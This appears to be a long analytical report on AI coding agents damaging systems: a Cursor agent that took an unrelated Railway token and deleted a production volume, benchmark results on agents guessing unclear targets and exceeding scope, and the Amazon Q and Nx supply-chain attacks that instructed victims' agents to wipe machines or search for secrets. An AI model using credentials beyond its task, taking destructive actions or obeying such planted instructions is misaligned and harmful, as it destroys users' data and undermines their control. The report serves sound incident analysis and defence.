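When an agent runs `kubectl`, the program attaches the developer's login automatically. The PocketOS agent took the more deliberate step of looking for a credential and putting it into a request. Claude Code's auto mode has a default rule against searching credential stores for usable tokens, but this agent was running in Cursor.

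It is less clear how a request meant for staging affected production. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. The agent's request contained a volume identifier but no environment. Staging and production may have shared that identifier, in which case deleting the volume could have removed the data from both. Otherwise, the agent picked the wrong identifier. Crane and Railway don't say which happened.

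### Why a rule about Railway's command-line tool would have missed it

Railway's documentation lists a command in its command-line tool for deleting volumes, `railway volume delete`. A developer worried about losing data could write a deny rule for that command, but the rule would not have matched the agent's request, which began with `curl`.

The request also skipped any checks in the tool, because a program that calls the API directly doesn't run the tool's code. In June 2026, Railway's published source code for its volume commands included a confirmation prompt and a check for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

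A deny rule for `curl` would leave the same gap as Copilot CLI's rule for `rm`, since Python can send the request too. A rule that matches the word `volumeDelete` would miss a `curl` command that reads the request from a file. Blocking network access to Railway's API would stop all of these variants, but it would also block every legitimate command that needs the API.

The request could have triggered a permission prompt if no rule allowed `curl`, but Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to require approval before running commands. A prompt would have shown an identifier beginning with `3d2c42fb` and nothing about production. A reviewer could still have wondered why a staging repair needed to delete a volume.

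Crane also blames Cursor. He writes that its documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments, but he doesn't say which ones PocketOS had turned on. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

### Crane's complaints and Railway's answers

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the token. It differs from Crane's mainly in what it says about the protections around them:

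| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The API deleted a production volume without asking anything | The API carries out authenticated requests because automated scripts depend on that; the dashboard delayed the same deletion by 48 hours |
| Token | Every token has full power, and nothing warned him of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
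| Backups | Railway stored them in the volume they were supposed to protect | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate disaster backups off-site |

Both are partly right about the token. Railway's *Public API* describes three types of token: an account token works everywhere its owner has access, a workspace token works on one team's resources, and a project token works in one environment of one project. So Crane was wrong that Railway offered no way to limit a token to an environment. But none of these types restricts which operations a token can perform within its scope.

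Limiting the token to one environment might not have saved the database. If the file had contained a project token for staging, Railway should have rejected a request to delete production data. But this token was for managing domains, and a company's customers normally use the domains of its production services. A project token for production could presumably have managed those domains, and might also have been able to delete the production volume. To rule that out, Railway would have had to offer a token that could only change domains, which is close to what Crane asks for when he says tokens should be limited by operation.

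### The dashboard and the API

Since August 2025, people who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had been able to restore it for 48 hours, a feature introduced in Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025). Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains the steps:

1. The dashboard collects the user's changes for review and sends them to the server together.
2. If a change is destructive, the server checks that the user is an administrator and has passed two-factor authentication, if the account uses it.
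3. It marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators.
4. It deletes the data when the time is up, unless someone cancels.

The code behind step 3 also had a branch that deleted the volume immediately if the caller had not asked for a delay or if the record of reviewed changes was missing. The agent's request probably took that branch, since it had no such record. The dashboard and outside programs use the same API, so the difference came from which operation they called.

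Railway knew about this difference before the PocketOS incident. Eleven days earlier, a customer with two volumes attached to one database tried to resolve the conflict with `volumeDelete` and deleted the one that held the production data. Replying to antjanlaban (2026) in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard and deleted immediately. The employee didn't offer recovery or mention the disaster backups that Abdelwahab says Railway keeps for every customer. The attention that Crane's post received may have helped PocketOS get its data back.

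Abdelwahab calls `volumeDelete`, which the agent used, a "legacy endpoint", but in mid-April Railway's documentation still presented it as the way to delete a volume through the API. The page had a one-sentence warning that the deletion was permanent, but it didn't mention that the dashboard offered a safer way.

### What Railway changed

Railway changed `volumeDelete` within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting a volume's backups, so they should no longer disappear immediately from the customer's view.

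Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would stop a mistaken deletion before it took effect, but every automated script that deletes volumes would also have to wait for a person to respond. With the delay, those scripts keep working, but someone has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. Crane noticed within minutes at PocketOS, but a volume that the company used once a month could be permanently deleted before anyone noticed.

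The delay may not prevent an outage either. When a user cancels a deletion, Railway's system prepares a change that restores the volume, which suggests that the service loses its storage in the meantime. PocketOS would probably still have gone offline that Friday, but only for minutes, instead of having to rely on a three-month-old copy for two days.

The new protection doesn't appear to cover wiping a volume, which erases its contents. After the change, a support reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss* offered the 48-hour window for deleted volumes and treated wiped ones separately. In November, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so customers who want protection against that need a copy elsewhere.

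Abdelwahab promised only to revisit how Railway presents the choice of token types, so that users can see how much access each one gives. By late November, the documentation had a table of token types and called the account token the broadest. OAuth lets a user approve specific permissions for an outside application, but the other types still differed only in where they worked.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may access, and the agent receives a short-lived token that nobody has to store in a file. He says the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that can only be true of what the agent does through the server. An agent that also has a shell and finds an old account token can still call the API directly.

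*Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Railway invalidated all API and project tokens created before an unrelated security breach, so old tokens are now less likely to work.

### The agent's explanation of itself

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. He published its answer, which he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not verified this or read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given.

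The model's answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it by continuing the text in its prompt, which by then presumably included the rules, the deletion request and a user asking for an explanation. Another model given the same text could have produced a similar apology without having deleted anything. The answer is a plausible account of what happened, but it doesn't reveal what in the prompt or the model's training led to the deletion request.

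Some of the agent's statements can be checked against a full transcript, which would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation and whether anyone had asked it to delete a volume. The transcript can't confirm the agent's claim that it had guessed unless the model wrote down that assumption before sending the request.

The answer also leaves out the token, although the agent gained access to production by taking that credential from an unrelated file. The one system rule it quotes in full forbids destructive git commands, such as a force push, unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume through an API arguably violates the spirit of that rule but not its wording. Crane treats the answer as proof that the agent ignored explicit safety rules, but for this rule, it could equally show that whoever wrote it had not thought of cloud storage.

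In Railway's account, Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's records could show the request and the token used, but not the agent's reasons, so this doesn't independently support Crane's post. Abdelwahab was probably relying on that post.

The text the model produced just before the request would be better evidence, though it might also leave out what mattered. A more direct test would be to run the same task many times from the same starting point, with and without one change, such as removing the token or extending the rule to cloud storage. If the agent deleted the volume much less often with the change, then what was changed had contributed to the deletion. Crane's post includes neither the earlier text nor such a test.

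## An experiment on unclear operations requests

In July 2026, Ji and colleagues published UnderSpecBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They ran each task many times, changing only the wording of the request. The task, the tools and the system stayed the same, so a difference in an agent's behaviour should come from the wording. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the test of Claude Code's auto mode, was a separate experiment.

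The requests are for ordinary operations work, such as deleting an old git branch, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, and none is malicious. The experiment measures whether an agent given an incomplete request changes only what the user meant it to change.

### Thirty-two versions of each request

The benchmark contains 69 tasks, each a simplified version of a real operation. For every task, the authors cite a public source on what the operation does or how it can go wrong, such as GitLab's report on the accidental deletion of its production database in 2017. They wrote one fully explicit request per task by hand, then produced the other versions by replacing parts of it along three axes:

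- Intent clarity has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, while the others remove context and add hints that the system is in production.
- Target certainty has four levels, from the exact name of one object to phrases such as "the old one", which fit several.
- Blast radius has two levels. The action affects either a contained, low-impact system or a shared or production system, where a mistake spreads to others and nobody can undo it.

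This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each request and 2,208 prompts in all. Only 138 of them, or one in 16, state both the action and the target in full.

Each agent worked in an isolated container with restricted network access and no permission prompts. Git, make and ordinary file commands were real. The benchmark simulated kubectl and helm (which installs and updates software on Kubernetes) because the real services needed too many resources to run in every container. The simulations accepted the real tools' options and reproduced their output and error codes.

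After each run, a program scored the result without using a language model. It compared the system's state before and after the run and checked the command logs, then recorded whether the agent had performed the intended action and whether it had made either of two errors. A wrong-target error means changing an object other than the intended one. Excess scope means doing something broader or more destructive than the task required. A run was a safe success if the agent performed the intended action and made neither error.

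### Deleting a crashing pod

In the task `delete-crashloop-pod`, the agent has to delete a pod that keeps crashing. The paper doesn't print its full prompts, so the wording and names in this example are invented. Suppose the `dev` namespace contains two crashing pods. The user wants to delete `worker-7d4` but keep `import-9k2`, because they still need it to find a bug.

A clear request would be "delete the pod worker-7d4 in the dev namespace". An unclear one would be "get rid of the broken pod". With the unclear request, the agent would probably run `kubectl get pods -n dev` and see two broken pods, with nothing to show which one the user means. Its next step determines the score:

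| Agent's next step | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl delete pod worker-7d4 -n dev` | No | No |
| `kubectl delete pod import-9k2 -n dev` | Yes | No |
| `kubectl delete pod worker-7d4 -n dev --force --grace-period=0` | No | Yes |
| `kubectl delete pods --all -n dev` | Yes | Yes |
| Asks which pod the user means | No | No |

The third command deletes the right pod but doesn't wait for Kubernetes to confirm that it has stopped. For this task, Ji and colleagues cite the Kubernetes documentation on forced deletion.

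Asking for clarification is the best response to the unclear request, but it doesn't count as a safe success because the agent hasn't deleted the pod. A careful agent would have a low rate of safe success on unclear requests, so the error rate is the fairer measure.

### How often the agents made errors

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of harness and model. OpenCode is an open harness that works with models from different companies. In the table, an agent "acted" if its run ended in a safe success or an error.

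| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Error | Errors as a share of acted runs | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
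| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract gives an error rate of 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs. According to the introduction, this rate covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the error rate is 27.0 to 46.3 percent.

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most errors. It made more errors because it acted more often. In the runs where it acted, its error rate was no higher than the other models'.

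Between 84 and 95 percent of runs with a wrong target also exceeded scope, depending on the combination. This is partly because the definitions overlap, since changing an object that belongs to someone else can count as both errors. As a result, the benchmark rarely separates a simple mix-up from an action that was too broad.

The paper also has an "under completion" column for runs with neither the intended action nor an error. These runs, safe successes and errors should add up to 100 percent in each row, but the totals are between 115 and 121 percent. The numbers would make sense if the column counted every run without the intended action, including those with errors. The other columns agree with the separately reported action rates, so the mistake doesn't seem to affect them.

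### When the target is unclear

Target certainty had the largest effect on the quality of the agents' actions. These are the combined results for runs in which the agent acted:

| | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest target | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Least clear target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Clearest intent | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Least clear intent | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |

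According to Ji and colleagues, the logs show that agents knew how to use the tools. When the target was unclear, the agents picked a plausible object from what they saw and acted on it. A vague description of the action did less harm than an unclear target, because an agent can often work out what to do with an object once it knows which one the user means.

The agents also acted less often when the target was unclear, in 59.5 percent of runs instead of 70.9 percent, but this wasn't enough to offset their worse choices. As a share of all runs, safe successes fell from about 48 to 5 percent, and errors rose from about 23 to 54 percent.

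Even when requests named the target exactly, agents exceeded the requested scope in almost a third of the runs in which they acted. Some of those requests were vague about the action, so clearer wording might have prevented some of the errors. The paper reports results for target clarity and action clarity separately and doesn't give the error rate for requests that were clear about both.

The combined figures are weighted towards DeepSeek-v4, which contributed more runs than any other combination, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. Based on the published action rates, it supplied about 44 percent of the runs if the other four combinations contributed equally.

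### The weak response to blast radius

The agents acted on unclear requests almost as often in high-impact cases (64.0 percent) as in low-impact cases (65.5 percent). Giving each combination equal weight lowers these figures to 55.9 and 58.0 percent, but the difference stays small. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5 percent in low-impact cases to 1.0 percent in high-impact cases. An engineer who isn't sure what a request means would probably hesitate longer on a production system than on a test system.

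Ji and colleagues conclude that agents react to what is missing from a request but not to how much damage the command could do. The design makes this less certain because the vaguer levels of intent also add hints that the system is in production, so many requests in the low-impact group already suggested a live system. Agents acted less often as intent became vaguer, with the rate falling from 72.3 to 58.5 percent, but some of that drop could have been caution about production.

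The container also stayed the same regardless of the impact stated in the request, so an agent that inspected its environment may have found little evidence that it was working in production.

An agent is sometimes right to carry out a high-impact request without stopping, such as when a user names one production pod and asks the agent to delete it. Caution matters most when the impact is high and the target is unclear, but the published comparison combines clear and unclear requests. It doesn't show these agents becoming much more careful as the stakes rise, so users shouldn't rely on the word "production" to make them stop and ask.

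### Shared control planes

The authors sort the tasks into nine groups by what the agent has to change. In seven of them, which cover work such as managing branches, build files and stored packages, excess scope occurred in 14.4 to 37.6 percent of all runs. The two groups that involve running systems did much worse:

| Group | Excess scope | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and traffic control | 59.8% | 16.6% |
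| Infrastructure, capacity and observability | 77.2% | 12.6% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to how far a change can spread. Deleting the wrong git branch affects one branch, but routing, alerting, quotas and log retention use settings that many programs share, so a change meant for one program can affect others.

The task `silence-known-dev-alert` shows how this could happen. Suppose a development server keeps sending a disk warning. An agent could silence that warning for that server only, or silence all disk warnings in the shared alerting system. Either change would stop the repeated warnings, but after the broader one, nobody would be alerted to a full disk in production.

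The agents also acted more often in these two groups. A run can't be both a safe success and a case of excess scope, so the agents must have acted in at least 76 percent of the deployment runs and about 90 percent of the infrastructure runs, compared with roughly 65 percent overall. Acting more often explains only part of the gap in excess scope. Among runs where the agents acted, at least 60 percent of the deployment runs and 77 percent of the infrastructure runs had excess scope, compared with about 55 percent across the benchmark.

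The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly because the groups differ in both tasks and tools. The division is also inexact. The deployment group includes deleting one crashing pod, even though a pod is a single object, while one of the other seven groups includes adding an expiry rule that could delete many stored files.

The paper's limitations section says the infrastructure group has only three tasks and a safe success rate near zero. But the paper's table lists seven tasks, the number needed to reach the total of 69, and its results give a rate of 12.6 percent. Even with seven tasks, one unusual task can move the group's rate by up to 14 percentage points.

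### What makes an agent ask

When agents didn't act, they usually asked a question or stopped after an analysis, a plan or a dry run. They rarely refused. Ji and colleagues used a language model to sort these endings, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with the model on 85.

Agents asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but the effect of vague intent was less regular. In Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose from 30.2 percent at the clearest level of intent to 63.1 percent at the third, then fell to 49.6 percent at the vaguest. The paper suggests that an unclear target gives the agent something specific to ask, such as which of two pods to delete, while a very vague request doesn't.

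The model made a large difference. Within OpenCode, Haiku asked in 38.3 percent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7 percent. The harness also mattered, at least for Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex and 10.5 percent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a separate tool, and they recommend harnesses that do this.

Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode, but the results don't show that this made it safer. It made errors in 32.6 percent of runs in Codex and 32.2 percent in OpenCode. In Codex, it also had fewer safe successes and ended fewer runs with a plan or dry run. Nobody answered its questions, so the benchmark can't show how many more tasks would have succeeded with answers.

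Other tests suggest that answers from users can help. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models had trouble telling clear programming requests from unclear ones, but that their performance improved by up to 74 percent when they could get the missing information from a user. In a case from *SWE-Journey* (2026), a user without programming skills asked for help fixing a forum's file uploads. Claude Opus 5 clarified the request and followed the required method for storing file locations, while GPT-5.6 Sol started correctly but went wrong after vague follow-up messages.

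An agent that asks about everything would bring back approval fatigue. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide when to ask often fail to ask necessary questions, while a method that looks for disagreements between several generated programs asks many unnecessary ones. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports better results from a multi-agent system that asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Both papers' results come from programming tasks, where a wrong guess is usually easier to reverse than the deletion of a cloud resource.

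### Why these are not incident rates

The authors made most of the requests unclear on purpose, and a different mix would produce a different error rate. The 27 to 46 percent range is therefore not an estimate of how often agents damage cloud systems in real sessions. Every error also counts equally, whether the agent deletes the wrong cache or takes down a live service.

Four of the five combinations used small models (Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini), and newer models may behave differently. Each task also has only one action marked correct, so a reasonable alternative can count as an error.

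In the experiment, no person or second model could stop a command before it ran. Ji and colleagues list ways that real use differs, such as human approval and the extra context in a real company. These differences should usually reduce errors, so for supervised work the rates are more likely to be too high than too low, although Ji and colleagues call them a "lower-bound stress test".

### Tests with newer models

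No one seems to have repeated UnderSpecBench with models from late 2026, and no later version of the paper appears to have corrected its inconsistencies. The closest comparison is *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 48 command-line tasks by removing or blurring the goal, the context or the restrictions on what the agent could do. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

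When restrictions were unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73.0 points. Part of this drop was unavoidable because some requests left out a restriction altogether, and agents could hardly follow a rule they hadn't seen. They respected omitted restrictions in only 4.7 percent of runs. The ambiguous restrictions are better evidence that newer models also guess, since agents respected those in 46.6 percent of runs, compared with 98.7 percent when the restrictions were clear.

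In UnderSpecBench, unclear context, which includes uncertainty about which object or source to use, had a different effect from an unclear target. Agents still respected the restrictions in about 92 percent of runs, but they completed only 21 to 30 percent of tasks instead of 77 percent. The type of work may explain the difference, since choosing the wrong source for a sales report makes the report wrong, while choosing the wrong pod deletes something.

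Huang and colleagues also found that the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. Most of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, which asked in 26.6 percent of runs with unclear requests, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent for the other three. UnderSpecBench compared harnesses for only two models, and the results differed between the two, so neither test supports a general rule about whether the harness or the model matters more.

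To estimate the value of an answer, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the fully specified task. This raised success on tasks with unclear goals by 15.3 points. On tasks with unclear restrictions, the share of runs that respected the restrictions rose by only 4.5 points, to 30.1 percent. The agents seldom asked questions in those runs, even though a missing restriction can do more damage than an unfinished task.

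A user can state the restriction without waiting for the agent to ask. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test on harmless tasks in which removing a sentence about the authorised scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that including such a sentence distorts a test, because the agent can follow the text without working out the limits itself. The same effect would be a good reason for a user to include the sentence.

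Requests in real sessions also have a history, which may clarify what a short message means. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took the beginnings of 100 real Claude Code sessions and had Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro continue them. Another model played the user and wrote the tool results, steering each session towards a situation that might lead the agent to overstep. The three models' average scores for overeager behaviour were only 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10.

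In one scenario, the simulated user asked only questions, such as why some code was slow. The model that scored the sessions flagged 6 to 31 percent of them, depending on the agent's model, as cases where the agent treated a question as an instruction to change something. Lim and Neo checked ten of the scoring model's verdicts by hand and estimated that only 55 percent of the flagged cases were real. If that share held for all three models, the range would be roughly 3 to 17 percent. When one simulated user asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change and replied that it was fully feasible.

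## Amazon Q and Nx: attackers who direct an agent on the victim's machine

In the accidents and experiments described so far, the agent's instructions came from someone entitled to give them, or from a researcher playing that person. In two attacks in the summer of 2025, malicious software on the victim's computer gave the agent the attacker's instructions, or tried to. The attackers relied on the victims' coding agents for access. Both were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software at its source so that people install the altered version themselves.

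### An instruction to delete, in an official release

Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, runs as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) or as a separate program in the terminal. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports nearly one million installations of the extension, though far fewer people may have received the altered version.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token". An attacker used this token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it. A second AWS bulletin (2025) explains how the token leaked. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, can automatically build changes that outsiders propose to a public project, which means running a stranger's code.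 The attacker's code read the token from the build environment's memory. The attacker also took the token for AWS's .NET development kit repository.

According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the malicious code was supposed to start the Amazon Q terminal program and have the agent wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources, using commands produced by its model.

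Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieced together most of the sequence from public GitHub records:

| Date in July 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13th, evening | The attacker adds the code to the repository |
| 17th, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0, which includes it |
| 18th, 23:21 | A proposed change removes the code that put the instruction into the release |
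| 19th, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23rd, 14:02 | The first news report appears |
| 24th, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first security notice |

Version 1.84.0 was therefore the newest release for about 31 hours. Three people reviewed the change that removed the code. Zenity Labs found that unusual for this project, so AWS staff probably knew the change wasn't routine. AWS issued its notice five days later, after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* had made the incident public. AWS also withdrew version 1.84.0, so nobody else could install it, and told existing users to update.

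### Whether the code ran

In its first notice, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved change to the code and that no end users were affected. Two days later, it said that the malicious code had reached users as part of the extension but had failed to execute because of a syntax error. According to the vulnerability entry in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code did run when the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling the Amazon Q terminal program. *CodeBreach*, from the cloud security company Wiz, also reports that the payload executed on users' machines before it failed. These accounts are consistent with AWS's second statement if AWS meant that the instruction never reached the agent.

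According to SC Media, the hacker told 404 Media that the wiper was defective on purpose, as a warning to see whether AWS would publicly admit to poor security. The claim is hard to check because a deliberate error and an accidental one look the same in the code. Zenity Labs found that the attacker had kept the instruction out of test builds, which shows some effort to get it into the release but fits either explanation. McLaughlin, in The Information, reports AWS's statement that no customer lost data, and judges that AWS failed the hacker's test of openness.

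Even without the syntax error, the attack would have worked only if the victim had the terminal program as well as the extension, with a working login, and the model accepted an instruction to wipe the machine. Deleting cloud resources also required an AWS credential with permission to delete them. There is no good estimate of how many of the extension's users met all these conditions. The Nx attack a month later provided measurements for a similar chain of conditions, but its agents had to search for files rather than delete them, and a model is presumably more willing to search.

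### Infected Nx packages on npm

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about six million installations a week from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. A vulnerability entered the project's GitHub automation on 21 August 2025, and the security researcher Adnan Khan pointed it out publicly that evening, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. The maintainers tried to remove the faulty code the next day, but an attacker could still reach it and exploited it on 24 August.

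*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the maintainers' account of the Nx attack. An automatic check on proposed changes ran text written by outsiders as code, with the repository's own permissions. The attacker exploited this to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages, then published infected versions on 26 August. They stayed on npm for four hours. The maintainers could tell that the infected packages hadn't come from their release system because the system's signature was missing, but npm also installs unsigned packages.

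Installing an infected package started a script. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the script collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables directly. It also looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the Amazon Q terminal program. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and asked it to list potentially sensitive files. The script itself then stole those files.

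The script uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, using the victim's login. Wiz thinks the attacker chose this route to avoid setting up servers that could give them away. Strumpflohner also tells victims to check their shell's startup files for a command, added by the attack, that shuts down the computer each time they open a terminal.

### How often the agents complied

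Wiz and GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, both analysed the uploaded data:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 1,000 of more than 1,700 affected users | 1,079 systems |
| Victims with at least one of the agents | About 50% | 33% |
| Result of the agents' search | Data stolen in under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 targeted systems wrote the list |

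In GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025), the 95 systems are 26 percent of those where the script called an agent. Wiz doesn't specify whether its "under a quarter" refers to all victims or only to those with an agent. Wiz found stolen files in 250 cases, which would fit a quarter of its whole sample. If the figure does refer to all victims, up to half of those with an agent lost files through it, a much higher share than GitGuardian's. The companies had different samples and counted different things, so neither result reliably measures how often agents comply.

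GitGuardian stresses that some agents refused because the request looked like credential theft, and suggests that such refusals could be a valuable, if unintended, security control. Wiz found that Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. If a quarter of GitGuardian's 366 systems had refused, that would explain about 90, or a third, of the 271 that didn't write the list.

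More mundane problems probably explain many of the other failures. Wiz found accounts without credit, faulty logins and errors in MCP server settings. Some installations of Claude Code did not start in bypass mode until the user had approved it. Developers who had already approved it for convenience presumably lost that protection. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini works only within the project folder by default. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder, and the script uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files.

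The attacker changed the instruction during those few hours, and at least three versions exist. One version described the search as authorised security testing. Wiz found that this wording led to refusals, so claiming permission seems to have made the models more likely to refuse.

Even where the search worked, the 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 different valid secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. Most of the secrets in the files were for AI services or cloud platforms, including AWS and Azure, so a few could have given the attacker direct access to live infrastructure. The earliest instruction focused on cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data when it published its analysis.

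### What the stolen tokens opened

Wiz found that almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours after GitHub deleted the public repositories that contained them.

On 28 August, the attackers used these tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. A token on one developer's laptop could thus expose credentials that colleagues had saved in shared code.

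GitHub then revoked tokens on a large scale, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5 percent still worked. But the attack continued, and from 31 August two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

Companies had trouble noticing the leaks because many appeared in employees' own GitHub accounts, outside the company's logs. Wiz notified more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known the attack affected them. Individuals also couldn't be sure whether their data had leaked. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440*, warns that GitHub may have deleted the repository before its owner saw it, and recommends replacing all credentials to be safe.

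This second stage depended little on the agents, because the script collected the GitHub tokens itself and would have found them even on a machine with no agent installed.

### What an installed agent adds for an attacker

| | Amazon Q | Nx |
|---|---|---|
| Altered software | An editor extension | npm packages |
| Purpose of the instruction | Deleting local files and cloud resources | Finding files that might hold secrets |
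| Did it reach the agents? | No, because of a syntax error | Yes, on many machines |
| Known damage | None | Over 2,000 leaked secrets and thousands of exposed private repositories |

Comparing the failed Amazon Q attack with the successful Nx attack is a poor way to judge how dangerous agents are in an attacker's hands. The Amazon Q attack failed before the instruction reached a model, and most of the Nx theft was carried out without a model.

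Malicious software gains no additional permissions on the computer by using an agent. A script that runs under the developer's account can read the same files and use the same logins as the agent, and it could run `aws` or `kubectl` itself.

Unlike a script, an agent can adapt to a machine the attacker has never seen. A script finds credentials only where its author thought to look, while an agent might also recognise a database password in somebody's meeting notes. To wipe a cloud account, an agent could list what exists and choose the commands as it goes, so the attacker doesn't have to write code for each kind of resource. Wiz also names novelty as a benefit, because security software may not recognise an attack that consists mainly of a paragraph of English. The victim's subscription pays for the model, and the attacker needs no account that the model's provider could trace or close.

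In return, the attack becomes less reliable. An ordinary script does the same thing on every machine, while this attack needed an installed agent, a working login and a model that followed the attacker's instructions. In *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, Wiz describes this as a trade-off between flexibility and consistency. The Nx attacker avoided most of the risk by using both methods and collecting the most valuable tokens with the script.

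Defences against prompt injection help little here, because the Nx script entered its text as the user's request. Claude Code's auto mode would therefore treat the attacker's instruction as the user's. The script could also choose which mode the agent started in. A sandbox for the agent's commands doesn't confine a script that runs outside it.

Removing secrets from the laptop helps against both the script and the agent. Strumpflohner advises developers not to keep tokens and keys as plain text in configuration files.

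### Later changes and the cases of 2026

Nx no longer uses a stored npm token. Its build system now authenticates to npm for each release, and a person must confirm the release with two-factor authentication. Outside contributors need approval before the project's automation runs on their changes. AWS replaced the leaked credentials and added protections against reading memory in some CodeBuild environments. It still advises customers not to build changes from untrusted contributors automatically.

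These measures make it harder to publish infected software, but they don't limit what such software can do with an installed agent. They also left gaps. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that four more of the company's repositories used a faulty filter to decide whose changes to build. An outsider could have used the flaw to gain administrative permissions.

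AWS also had to fix the Amazon Q plugins themselves. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), opening a malicious project could make the plugins run commands from the project's configuration files. SC Media reports that this could have exposed active cloud credentials, and that AWS released a patch in May, about three weeks after it learned of the problem. SC Media says the commands ran without the user's consent, whereas AWS says the user first had to mark the project as trusted.

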